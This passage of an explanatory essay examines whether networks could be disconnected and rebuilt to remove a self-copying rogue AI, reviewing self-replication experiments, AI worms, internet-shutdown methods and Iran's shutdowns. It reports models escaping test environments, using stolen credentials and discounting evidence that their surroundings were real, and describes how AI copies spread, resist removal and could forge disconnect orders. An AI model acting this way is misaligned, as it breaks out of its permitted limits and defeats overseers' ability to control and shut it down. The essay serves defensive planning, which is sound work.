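# Could society survive disconnecting and rebuilding its networks to remove a rogue AI?

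## What a self-spreading AI is and why removing it might mean rebuilding networks

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside anyone's control. The hardest kind to deal with would also copy itself from machine to machine, so switching off one computer would leave the other copies running. If such a system spread widely, a government or a group of companies might conclude that removing it one machine at a time was hopeless. They could instead disconnect the networks, wipe or replace whatever the AI might have reached, and reconnect only what they could show to be clean.

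Nobody has tried to disconnect and rebuild the networks of a whole country, let alone the world. But single organisations have rebuilt their networks after destructive malware, and whole regions have lived through long outages. There is therefore experience with parts of the operation, but only estimates for the rest.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the company that made it. A model's size is usually measured by how many of these numbers, or parameters, it has. Small models have up to about 30 billion, and some of the largest may have more than 5 trillion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). Each parameter takes up between half a byte and two bytes, depending on how coarsely it is rounded, so a model with 26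 billion parameters makes a file of roughly 13 to 52 gigabytes. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs, and a self-copying system could most easily copy these "open-weight" models.

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers with no human input (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Worms have existed for decades without AI. An AI worm would copy its weights to each machine it took over, or download them again from a public site, and run the model there.

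Three more terms come from standard responses to computer intrusions. Containment means stopping the AI from spreading and acting, without yet removing it. Eradication means removing every copy that could start it again. This is the hardest step, because a single working copy is enough to undo it. Recovery means restoring services once the AI has been contained and eradicated.

### What the experiments of 2026 measured

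In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested whether five leading AI models could replicate themselves. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks covering what a model would need to do: obtain money and computers, get its weights out of the developer's control, set itself up on a new machine, and stay there. They found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models managed many of the separate steps and were improving fast.

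About a year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety group Palisade Research, tested the parts together. It measured how often models given a target computer could get a working copy onto it. An attempt counted only if the copy included both the weights and the surrounding software that lets a model act. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33% of attempts. A larger relative with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6–19%. Among the closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, up from 6% and 0% for their predecessors. A successful copy could also go on to attack the next machine.

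The 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another model's weights, not how well it can escape. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that closed models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes how the researchers also told the models to replicate and pointed them at machines with deliberate weaknesses. The experiment tested ability and left open whether a model would do any of this unprompted.

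In June, a mostly university team tested an AI-driven worm on a whole network rather than on single targets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and connected devices. The worm they released on it used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human guidance. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself onto 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

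Two findings from the June study bear on removal. The first is that the worm worked out a separate approach to each machine. By reading published warnings, it even exploited three weaknesses that had become public only after its model's training ended. The 2017 worm WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days, but it carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the weaknesses it relied on was enough to interrupt it. The second finding is that the network of copies had, in the paper's words, "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation", because machines with a graphics processor ran the model and weaker machines sent their questions to them.

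A worm might spread more or less easily on a real network than it did in this experiment. The team had planted common weaknesses on all 33 machines, and a company that keeps its systems up to date would offer fewer ways in. But the team also gave the worm no means of hiding and built in features to limit its spread, whereas a real worm might be able to hide and have no such limits.

Zhou and Freeman's study, which Anthropic published on 12 October, tested how little hardware a rogue AI could run on. Most people had assumed it would need expensive processors. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model got itself running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, or about $825 in total. No box had enough memory to hold the model, but together they ran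 it at 0.39 tokens a second, or about one token every two and a half seconds. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a thousand-token plan would have taken about 43 minutes.

The copying test used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the full cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

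Anthropic's network was weak by design. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) lists the limits that the researchers stated. The devices had an opening that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on success in the real world. The emulated devices lacked the capacity for the model that directed the copying, so the researchers hosted it on another server. A different model ran on TV boxes but did not spread, so no single test included a model that ran on the machines it spread to. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

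They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate, and that small replicators may become possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate. They also expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices taking days to double. That doubling time is a projection, and nobody has observed it outside a test network.

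### Amodei's warning and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a starker warning a month earlier in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (12 September 2026). He wrote that within six to twelve months, AI agents acting together might seize control of the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common direction) that defenders could not get rid of, and that the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars (Sabin, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, 2026). Amodei was picturing a more capable version of the system behind an incident that summer, according to Franzen (*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, 2026).

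In that July incident, OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

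Several security experts blamed these episodes almost entirely on human carelessness, as Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents had done what their training rewarded, inside test environments with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. Both may well be right about the cause, but the cause matters less for removal, since a system that spreads because somebody misconfigured a test is as hard to remove as one that spreads for any other reason.

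The objection more relevant to removal concerns computing power. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the AP that today's most capable models need massive data centres merely to run, and that few places in the world could host them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an AI swarm has "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because it needs a model and something to run it on. He said an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to keep going. With an AI swarm, a company can watch its own model and cut it off, and somebody has to pay for the computing if the model is an open one.

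This constraint still holds for the largest models, but the 2026 experiments have weakened it for small ones. The June worm ran on machines it had captured, so it didn't have to pay for computing, and the TV boxes suggest that even very weak hardware can be pooled. Thickstun said he would find the fears more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate on other systems. The May and June studies had arguably supplied some by then, but only for models well below the frontier and in networks that the researchers had made easy to enter.

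Anthropic's October study drew mixed reactions. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters it was an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). In the same report, Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more troubled, mainly by the prospect of a worm that can improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the likelihood of the scenario was "not zero" but that it wasn't guaranteed either. She thought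 it was reasonable to consider, but warned against treating it as a prediction.

Ji's position seems the best supported. Every step in the process has worked somewhere under favourable conditions, but nobody has shown the whole process working against networks whose owners were trying to defend them. This evidence only weakly supports Amodei's date, but it is reason enough to work out beforehand what removal would involve, which depends heavily on where the copies are.

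### Where copies could live

**Data centres** are the only places that can run the largest models. Removing an AI from one is simple in principle. The operator stops the job, deletes the weights and cancels the passwords and keys that the AI was using. The sites are few, they have staff, and their owners can cut the power. The hard part is knowing which job to stop. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told the AP that an AI might rent computing from a cloud provider, either paying for it itself or using the account of a customer who has not noticed. It might also stay on its developer's machines. In a May 2026 report that Wiblin discusses, METR, an organisation that tests how dangerous AI models are, looked at how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use unreleased models internally, and concluded that models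 now had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments. To clear data centres, operators would therefore have to trace every job on their machines to a person who knows about it.

**Ordinary computers.** Office servers, workstations and home machines with a good graphics card can run small models. The usual remedy is to disconnect the machine, wipe it, reinstall its software from a trustworthy source and change every password stored on it. In a network like the one in the June study, machines too weak to run the model would also need cleaning, because they can pass the infection on. The weight file in the Palisade study was about 119 gigabytes, and Live Science's experts thought a transfer that large would stand out on a monitored network, but many networks have nobody monitoring them. Sending the file takes more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits a second, but only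 about 16 minutes at a gigabit a second, which is a common speed inside companies.

**Cheap connected devices.** TV boxes, cameras and smart ovens have little computing power, but there are a great many of them and hardly anyone administers them. Owners usually can't inspect them and often can't reinstall the software. Removal would depend on the manufacturer sending out an update (if it still exists), the internet provider blocking the device, or millions of people unplugging theirs. It helps defenders that a model split across 15 boxes presumably stalls when it loses one, until another box takes over the missing piece.

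A rogue AI can run on **rented access to a company's model** instead of its own weights. Some AI agents consist of a few small text files, around 50 kilobytes in all, which describe the agent's character, aims and past actions. A freely available program sends these files over the internet to a company's model, which generates the agent's next actions. Copying such an agent to a new server takes less than a second, and many services will host it cheaply or for free. The company can stop the agent by closing the account or refusing its requests. SecureWorld's *Alert* gives an example from June, when access to Anthropic's Mythos was switched off, and contrasts it with GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall. But the company first has to recognise the agent's requests among those of its legitimate customers, and the text files survive the cut-off. Whoever or whatever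 holds them can use them with another provider, or with an open-weight model on a captured machine.

A capable system would probably occupy more than one of these places. The worm in the June study already used both strong and weak machines, and Anthropic's researchers suggest that a replicator that starts on household devices might later spread to data-centre processors.

### When removing copies one at a time is enough

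Removal machine by machine is the right response to most intrusions so far, and it would also be right for many rogue AIs. It works if the copies are few and found early, if the model is so large that only a limited number of sites can run it, or if all the copies depend on one company's service. It can also work against a widespread worm if the worm relies on a weakness that a patch will close. The agents in the summer's incidents acted from test environments that their developers or testing partners ran, and ending the test stops such an agent.

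The approach fails when copies appear faster than people can remove them, and some arithmetic shows how soon that happens. If the number of copies doubles every *T* days, it grows each day by a factor of 2^(1/*T*). With a doubling time of a week, that is about 10% a day. With three days, which would fit Anthropic's "days", it is 26%. Merely to hold the number steady, defenders have to clean as many machines each day as the AI adds:

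| Infected machines | Cleaned per day to stand still, doubling in 7 days | Cleaned per day to stand still, doubling in 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 100 | about 260 |
| 100,000 | about 10,000 | about 26,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 104,000 | about 260,000 |

A large company's technicians could clean a few hundred machines a day. Assuming one person can clean eight machines in a working day, which is probably generous for devices scattered across private homes, cleaning 260,000 a day would take more than 32,000 people working full-time. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Real growth would slow as the AI ran out of vulnerable machines, and manufacturers that have a way to send automatic updates can clean many devices at once.

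A cleaned machine can also be reinfected within hours if it rejoins an infected network with the same weakness, and a worm that adapts may get in by another route even after that weakness is patched. Defenders also have to find every copy, because any they miss can start spreading again. Machines therefore have to be cleaned somewhere the AI cannot reach, which is the argument for isolation, meaning cutting a machine, an organisation, a region or a country off from other networks. Isolation does not remove the AI, but it slows or ideally stops the spread, which gives people time to clean at the pace they can manage.

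Most conceivable cases call for isolating far less than a whole country's networks. In the extreme case, a rogue AI spreads by many routes, is present in several of the four places at once and spreads again faster than anyone can remove it. The remaining option is then to take the networks down and rebuild them from parts known to be good.

### The order of the operation

The work then falls into six steps. They overlap, and the second lasts as long as all the others together.

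1. **Cut.** Network operators sever the connections that the AI uses to spread and to act.
2. **Sustain.** People still need water, food, electricity, medical care and some way to pay while the networks are down.
3. **Clean.** Technicians look for stored copies of data and software from before the intrusion, and for hardware they can trust.
4. **Rebuild.** They wipe or replace the affected machines and reinstall them from that clean material, still offline.
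5. **Restart.** Services come back in an order that follows what each needs in order to run, so that a telephone exchange, for instance, waits for its power supply.
6. **Reconnect.** Operators join the rebuilt networks to one another a piece at a time, watching each piece for a surviving copy before they add the next.

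## Cutting the connections

The internet consists of many separately run networks whose owners have agreed to carry one another's traffic. Phone companies, large universities and cloud providers all run such networks. Since nobody owns the whole internet, nobody can simply switch it off. Anyone who wants to cut the connections has to interfere with how these networks find and reach each other.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI that had spread across the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He considered shutting down the internet through its routing system, through its naming system and by physical disconnection. Much of his pessimism comes from assuming that the United States would act alone,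 since some of the obstacles he found would be smaller if other governments and companies had agreed beforehand to help.

### How traffic gets across, and who could stop it

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. Neighbouring networks pass these announcements on, and routers use them to choose paths. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks no longer have a route to it, even though every cable is intact. An operator can withdraw its own routes within minutes. To stop most traffic worldwide, the largest operators, known as "Tier 1" networks, would all have to do so at about the same time. They own the backbone of the internet and can reach all of it through agreements to exchange traffic with one another for free. Traffic inside each network would continue.

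Vermeer thinks a mass withdrawal by the Tier 1 networks would make nearly the entire internet unreachable, but only if demanding conditions were met. The US government would have to gain control of almost all these companies at once, although most are probably foreign and nobody publishes a full list of them. The companies would then have to be able to stop routing quickly. The AI would also have to be unable to set up fast replacement routes through smaller and private networks. Vermeer doubts this last condition would hold, because a capable AI might set up such routes through systems it already controlled. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large anomaly and might reverse it automatically.

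He considers a shortcut that uses BGPSec, a security extension that lets networks check cryptographically that a route announcement is genuine. Its certificates go back to five regional registries, so whoever controlled the registries could make other networks reject a Tier 1 company's routes. But hardly anyone uses BGPSec. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security initiative, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

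The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates the name of a website into the numerical address that routers need. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run using nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer regards DNS as perhaps the easier target. Many servers lower down keep copies of recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Any machine that already had the numerical address it needed could still connect. Shutting down DNS would therefore work only if the US could take over all 12 operators, there were too few stored copies to keep lookups working, and the AI needed names at all. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem". An AI can keep a list of addresses, so losing DNS would probably hurt the people trying to organise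 the clean-up more than the AI.

Physical disconnection would be more robust. Many networks pass traffic to one another at internet exchange points, which are buildings full of equipment. Estimates of how many operate range from just over 1,000 to more than 1,500, but a handful, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, handle a disproportionate share of international traffic. Staff could cut the power to one exchange in minutes, but disconnecting all of them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

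Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, and over 600 were in use or planned in early 2025. A government can order the companies that run the landing stations on its coast to switch off their equipment, and they could presumably comply the same day. That would cut traffic between continents but not within them. Large content companies also have private fibre, private undersea cables and private links to other networks, none of which pass through a public exchange. Only the companies at either end can switch these off, and outsiders may not know they exist.

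Satellite terminals bypass the cables and exchanges near the user. The satellite operator can refuse service to a terminal or a whole area, but a government without authority over the operator has few options. On 30 September 2026, an Iranian deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink, the satellite service of the US company SpaceX, spread widely in Iran, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, interpreted this mostly as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, and noted that terminals with batteries or generators might stay online during a power cut.

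Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the entire internet fast enough to be useful. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though networks could reroute much of it. In NYU Tandon's *What would it take to shut down the entire internet?*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, compares shutting down the internet to closing all the roads in the world.

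Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, on Vermeer's account, and people would have to coordinate its eradication without the internet.

His paper also covers two options that do not involve the network. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse that might destroy electronics on the ground. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 weapons to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. He finds this option highly unattractive because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse by an unpredictable amount, the power grid would suffer enormous damage, and other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for an attack.

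The other option is software that spreads from machine to machine as the rogue AI does, and either finds and deletes the AI or uses up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work but highly speculative, partly because a program independent enough to beat the rogue AI might also escape control.

### What happened in Egypt and Iran

Governments have used such methods to cut off whole countries, usually to suppress protest. Egypt's shutdown was the closest to Vermeer's mass withdrawal of routes. Late on 27 January 2011 the government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect, and within about twenty minutes they had withdrawn some 3,500 routes, most of what Egypt had. One provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed connected for a few more days. The others announced their routes again on 2 February. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,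 estimated the direct cost at at least $90 million, or about $18 million a day.

Such an order is easier to carry out in Iran because nearly all the country's international traffic passes through the central gateway of a state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. In 2019 the company still relied partly on withdrawing the routes it announced to other networks. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iranian address blocks visible to the rest of the world fell from 85% to 55% that year. In the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026, the share stayed between 80% and 88% because the gateway kept announcing routes but discarded the traffic.

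Vermeer does not discuss this method, which has a stronger record than any of the three methods he covers. An operator can undo it by deleting a rule, and can let some users through while blocking the rest. It also avoids the problem of replacement routes, as long as all traffic has to pass through the operator's routers and the AI does not control them.

| Shutdown | Method | Traffic at its lowest | Time until broad reconnection |
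|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January–February 2011 | Providers withdrew their routes | Near zero on most networks | About 5 days |
| Iran, June 2025 | National gateway filtered traffic | Down about 90% | 12 days, with under 3 near-total |
| Iran, January 2026 | Gateway discarded traffic, and the state also cut domestic networks and phones | Effectively zero | 19 days |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | Gateway discarded traffic but let approved users through | Well under 1% | 88 days |

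In June 2025, during the war with Israel, Iran's authorities restricted internet access by combining false DNS answers, packet inspection and a short list of permitted protocols. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, put the resulting fall in international traffic at about 90%. According to the Internet Society, disruption began on 13 June, became nearly total on 18 June, and eased from 21 June until service returned on 25 June. The country still looked connected to outside observers, which gave Miaan Group, ASL19 and IODA's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025) its title. Cui, in *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear*, reported that researchers who tested individual services instead of routes saw the cut expand in phases and the recovery come unevenly.

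Iran's cut of 8 January 2026 went further. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* records traffic falling by nearly 90% in the half hour from 16:30 UTC and effectively stopping by 18:45. The state also disabled the domestic network it had spent over a decade building, along with mobile phones, landlines and even the SIM cards that normally gave favoured users unrestricted access. Outside monitors still got answers to about 3% of their test messages.

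Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes how service returned in steps. Text messages came back on 15 and 16 January, domestic platforms by the 17th, and a few foreign services, such as Google Search, from around the same time. In the last days before broader access resumed on the 27th, traffic repeatedly came back and vanished, sometimes several times in a day. By 12 February, traffic had reached only 59% of its earlier level.

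On 28 February, as US and Israeli air strikes began, the authorities cut the country off again. Kentik, which measures internet traffic, saw most of the country's traffic disappear at 07:06 UTC and some of the remainder almost five hours later. The shutdown lasted until 26 May, or 88 days counting from the first drop (some counts give 86 or 87, depending on where they start). *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) gives Libya's 2011 shutdown as the most recent longer case. It lasted nearly six months, in a country with a fifteenth of the population.

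DW reported that most Iranians kept access to domestic networks and state media this time. The state also had an exemption system ready, which it had lacked in January. Officials and regime allies had unfiltered SIM cards, and mobile companies sold a service called Internet Pro to approved businesses. By mid-April the Chamber of Commerce had confirmed that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register. Madory found that traffic was by then orders of magnitude higher than in January's first ten days, but still a small fraction of normal.

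Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka looked at which Iranian machines outsiders could still reach. Before the shutdowns, scans had found about 935,000 hosts that responded from the open internet. In late March, they found 10,000 to 11,000, or around 1%. Many of these belonged to the core of the mobile phone network, data centres and the state backbone. Others stayed reachable because their traffic never went through the gateway. The hosting company ArvanCloud was reachable almost entirely through sites abroad. SabaIdea, which runs Iranian video services, kept 5 of its 15 address blocks online through a foreign content-delivery network, whose addresses Iran could not block without affecting the network's other customers.

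Reconnection was slow, even though nothing had been wiped and the gateway only had to stop blocking traffic. On the first day, Cloudflare (2026) measured a peak of 40% of the year's highest traffic. Two days later, traffic was at about 60% of its level before January, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). The head of the gateway company said that restoring traffic after such a long disruption took several days. Filterwatch found that connections were being deliberately slowed and that this caused much of the shortfall, so we can't use these figures to estimate how fast a government that wanted to reconnect could do it.

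### What the shutdowns cost

Monitors measured the traffic, but all figures for losses are estimates, and those for Iran differ widely. Factnameh (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, multiplied the country's daily output of about $1,016 million by the digital economy's 4% share and got roughly $40 million a day. This assumes that the shutdown stopped the whole digital economy and nothing else. Afshin Kolahi of the Iranian Chamber of Commerce gave a similar $30–40 million for direct damage and $70–80 million with indirect effects. The communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said more than $35 million, according to Iran International.

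Other figures are much lower. In Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*, one of Hashemi's deputies put direct losses in the digital sector at about $14 million a day. The Iran Blockchain Association used field data and interviews with executives to estimate losses of $16.6–44.3 million, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days*. Financial Tribune reported the lowest figure, the ministry's own $2.2 million a day for digital businesses during the war, and listed telecommunications companies' losses separately.

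At $40 million a day, 88 days would cost about $3.5 billion, or 1% of Iran's annual output. At $80 million a day, the cost would be $7 billion, or nearly 2%. The air strikes make it hard to attribute these losses to the shutdown, since a shop that lost its customers in March may have lost them because of the war. The minister reported a loss of about $170 million in one month and a 30% drop in the digital economy for June 2025, when Iran was also at war (Iran International's *Internet cuts cost Iran tech jobs and $170m in losses, minister says* (2025)).

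These figures should not be used as estimates of what it would cost to disconnect and rebuild a society's networks. The longest shutdown left domestic networks running. January's blackout at first cut those too, and the ministry said it had hurt businesses more. A richer country that does more of its work online would presumably lose a larger share of its output. Even with domestic services available, 47.5% of Iranians in a national survey reported damage to their business or income, 36.1% reported disruption to education, and only about 16% had noticed no real effect on their lives.

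### What a border cut would do to a self-copying AI

Cutting a country off from the global internet, as Iran did, would slow a rogue AI's movement across the border but leave it free to spread at home. If one copy survived inside the country and the number of copies doubled every week, there could be about 6,000 after 88 days, unless the AI ran out of vulnerable machines first. Only the method Iran used in January, which also disabled the domestic network, would have interfered with that growth, and Iran kept the domestic network down for little more than a week.

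The border cut would be most effective against AI agents that rent access to a foreign company's model. They would stop at once, unless they had an exempt connection or could find another model inside the country. The cut would also separate copies in different countries that had been dividing work. But a copy with its own weights could continue without outside help.

Slow links that survive the cut are less of a problem for the defenders than fast ones, because model weights are so large. Sending a 26-billion-parameter model abroad over a satellite terminal that uploads 10 megabits a second would take 3 to 12 hours, depending on how much the model is compressed. Sending an agent made up of 50 kilobytes of text would take a fraction of a second. So if only a few terminals survived, moving new copies between countries would be slow, but existing copies could still exchange plans with little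 difficulty. In January, thousands of people in Iran got online through Starlink terminals even though the state was trying to prevent it.

Exemptions would be harder to handle. Iran gave them to people and companies it considered loyal or economically important, and had no reason to check whether their computers were infected. In a rogue AI emergency, hospitals, banks and network engineers would all have good reasons to ask to stay connected, but any of their machines might be carrying a copy of the AI. A safer rule would exempt particular exchanges of data, such as a payment message in a fixed format, and give nobody a general connection.

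Iran justified its cuts partly as a defence against cyberattack. Hashemi said in May that about 500 communications sites had been attacked during the war, and Filterwatch infers from this that cyberattacks continued despite the shutdown. He may have been counting physical attacks as well. In any case, cutting international connections does not stop an attacker who is already inside the country's networks or who uses one of the exempt connections.

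It can also be hard to tell whether a cut has worked. Anyone watching only Iran's route announcements would have missed both shutdowns of 2026. Scans of the country's addresses were also misleading, because after each reconnection they found about 3.6 times as many hosts as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the excess to gateway equipment that was replying for machines that did not exist. They got a reliable picture only by sending test messages to every announced address block from five cities abroad and comparing the replies with the other data. To confirm that a region was isolated, defenders would need to run similar tests from both inside and outside it, and a rogue AI in control of a router could deliberately send false replies.

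### One organisation, a sector, a country or the world

The smallest useful cut isolates **one organisation**. Its staff can make the cut within an hour without anyone else's agreement, and its neighbours keep their services. It suits an AI whose location the defenders know. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutting down an AI relatively straightforward while it is confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could do it once it has spread widely across personal computers. Vermeer excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, from his study because they lack global reach, though he thinks they would probably be better wherever defenders can identify specific targets. An isolated organisation still has to reconnect eventually to customers and suppliers who may be infected.

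A **sector**, such as electricity or banking, could leave the public internet while its members kept private links among themselves, which would let them keep providing their shared service. The members often buy the same equipment and answer to the same regulator, so they can agree on a procedure more easily. The cut would work best as a precaution, before the AI has entered the sector's systems, because the private links would otherwise spread it among companies that everyone depends on. The sector would also need a working closed network beforehand. Iran's domestic network shows, on a larger scale, that building one is possible but takes years.

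In **a country**, a single government has authority over the operators, the landing stations and (usually) the exchanges, and can enforce a decision to disconnect. The case for disconnecting is strongest for a country with few infections, which could keep further copies out while it removes those it has. How fast a country could disconnect depends on how many connections it has to the outside. Iran, with one dominant gateway, needed about two hours. The United States has many large operators and no such gateway, though Vermeer thinks that getting all US-based Tier 1 companies to withdraw their routes might isolate it from the rest of the world. Countries that run much of their economy on foreign cloud services would lose those services as well as access to foreign websites.

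Cutting connections worldwide would leave no infected region from which the AI could return. But if Vermeer is right about the technical obstacles, no single government could do this, and a large country that refused to take part would give the AI a refuge. Governments might get most of the benefit if each isolated its own country at roughly the same time, since the AI would then be trapped in many separate places and defenders could clean them at different speeds. Governments that may distrust each other would still have to agree, but nobody would have to seize control of foreign companies.

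Responders can also start at a smaller scale and move to a larger one. Isolating a few hundred organisations in the first days may make a national cut unnecessary, and it gives investigators time to learn how the AI spreads. But if the number of copies doubles every three days, it grows about 25-fold in two weeks, so waiting for certainty before moving to a larger scale would be risky.

### Disconnecting by agreement and working without the network

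Much of the difficulty Vermeer describes comes from having to take control of operators who have not agreed to disconnect. Operators who had signed an agreement in advance could disconnect themselves. Each already controls its own routers and knows about private links that no outsider has listed. They could set up their automatic safeguards to allow a planned mass withdrawal, or choose Iran's method of discarding traffic, which is easier to reverse. Vermeer concludes that planning before a crisis would make rapid local, regional and national responses possible, and he prefers these to a unilateral global one.

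Under such an agreement, an operator that disconnects would lose its income at once and might lose its customers to a rival that stays online. The members would therefore need compensation, or a rule that binds all large operators equally. They would also need to settle who may give the order to disconnect. By the Iranian estimates, a false alarm might cost even a mid-sized economy with its domestic services still running tens of millions of dollars a day.

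Forged messages are perhaps the more serious danger. A rogue AI could forge the order to disconnect and cause the outage itself, or forge the all-clear and get the networks reconnected while it was still on them. Operators could guard against this with codes on paper and calls between people who know each other's voices, though they would still need a code on those calls because AI can now copy voices well. It would also help them to agree beforehand on the conditions for reconnecting, since these would be hard to negotiate once the networks were down.

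*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Network engineers would have to practise too, because their contact lists, passwords, network diagrams and repair manuals are often on the systems they would be disconnecting. Before disconnecting, a team needs copies of these on paper or on a computer that has never been online, and an agreed time and place for its next meeting.

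Once the networks are down, thousands of teams still have to tell each other what they have found. If investigators in one city discover how the AI hides, everyone else needs to know before they reconnect a machine that looks clean. Telephones may not work, because many calls now travel over the same equipment as internet traffic. In January, Iran's landlines went down along with its internet. Radio and couriers would work almost anywhere, but more slowly.

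A deliberately slow data link would be a reasonable compromise. At 9,600 bits a second, which some radio equipment can reach, a page of text takes a couple of seconds to send. The weights of even a tightly compressed 26-billion-parameter model would take about 125 days. An infected machine could still use the link to send instructions to other copies of the AI, and an agent's 50 kilobytes of text would take only 42 seconds. Operators could reduce that risk by having a person read each message and retype it on a separate computer.

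Iranians coordinated a fair amount without official help. In a survey about the June 2025 shutdown cited by Filterwatch, 76% of respondents said they had helped others, from recommending tools to setting them up in person. In January, volunteers shared files and installed software for one another, and a messaging app that needed only the domestic network served hundreds of thousands of people. In a rogue AI emergency, though, passing files from hand to hand could also spread the infection, so volunteers would need a way to check the files they received.

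## Mapping which services fail when networks are cut

Disconnecting networks to contain a rogue AI also disconnects the people who run power stations, pharmacies and food warehouses. Some failures, such as online shops closing, are easy to foresee, but others would surprise even the staff responsible, because few organisations know everything their suppliers rely on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that losing digital infrastructure could set off a catastrophe in supply chains. He still includes network shutdowns among the measures for a serious incident, and argues that leaders will be readier to order one if they know the harm will be manageable. To judge that, they need a dependency map, a record of which other services each service needs to run or restart.

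### How to make a dependency map

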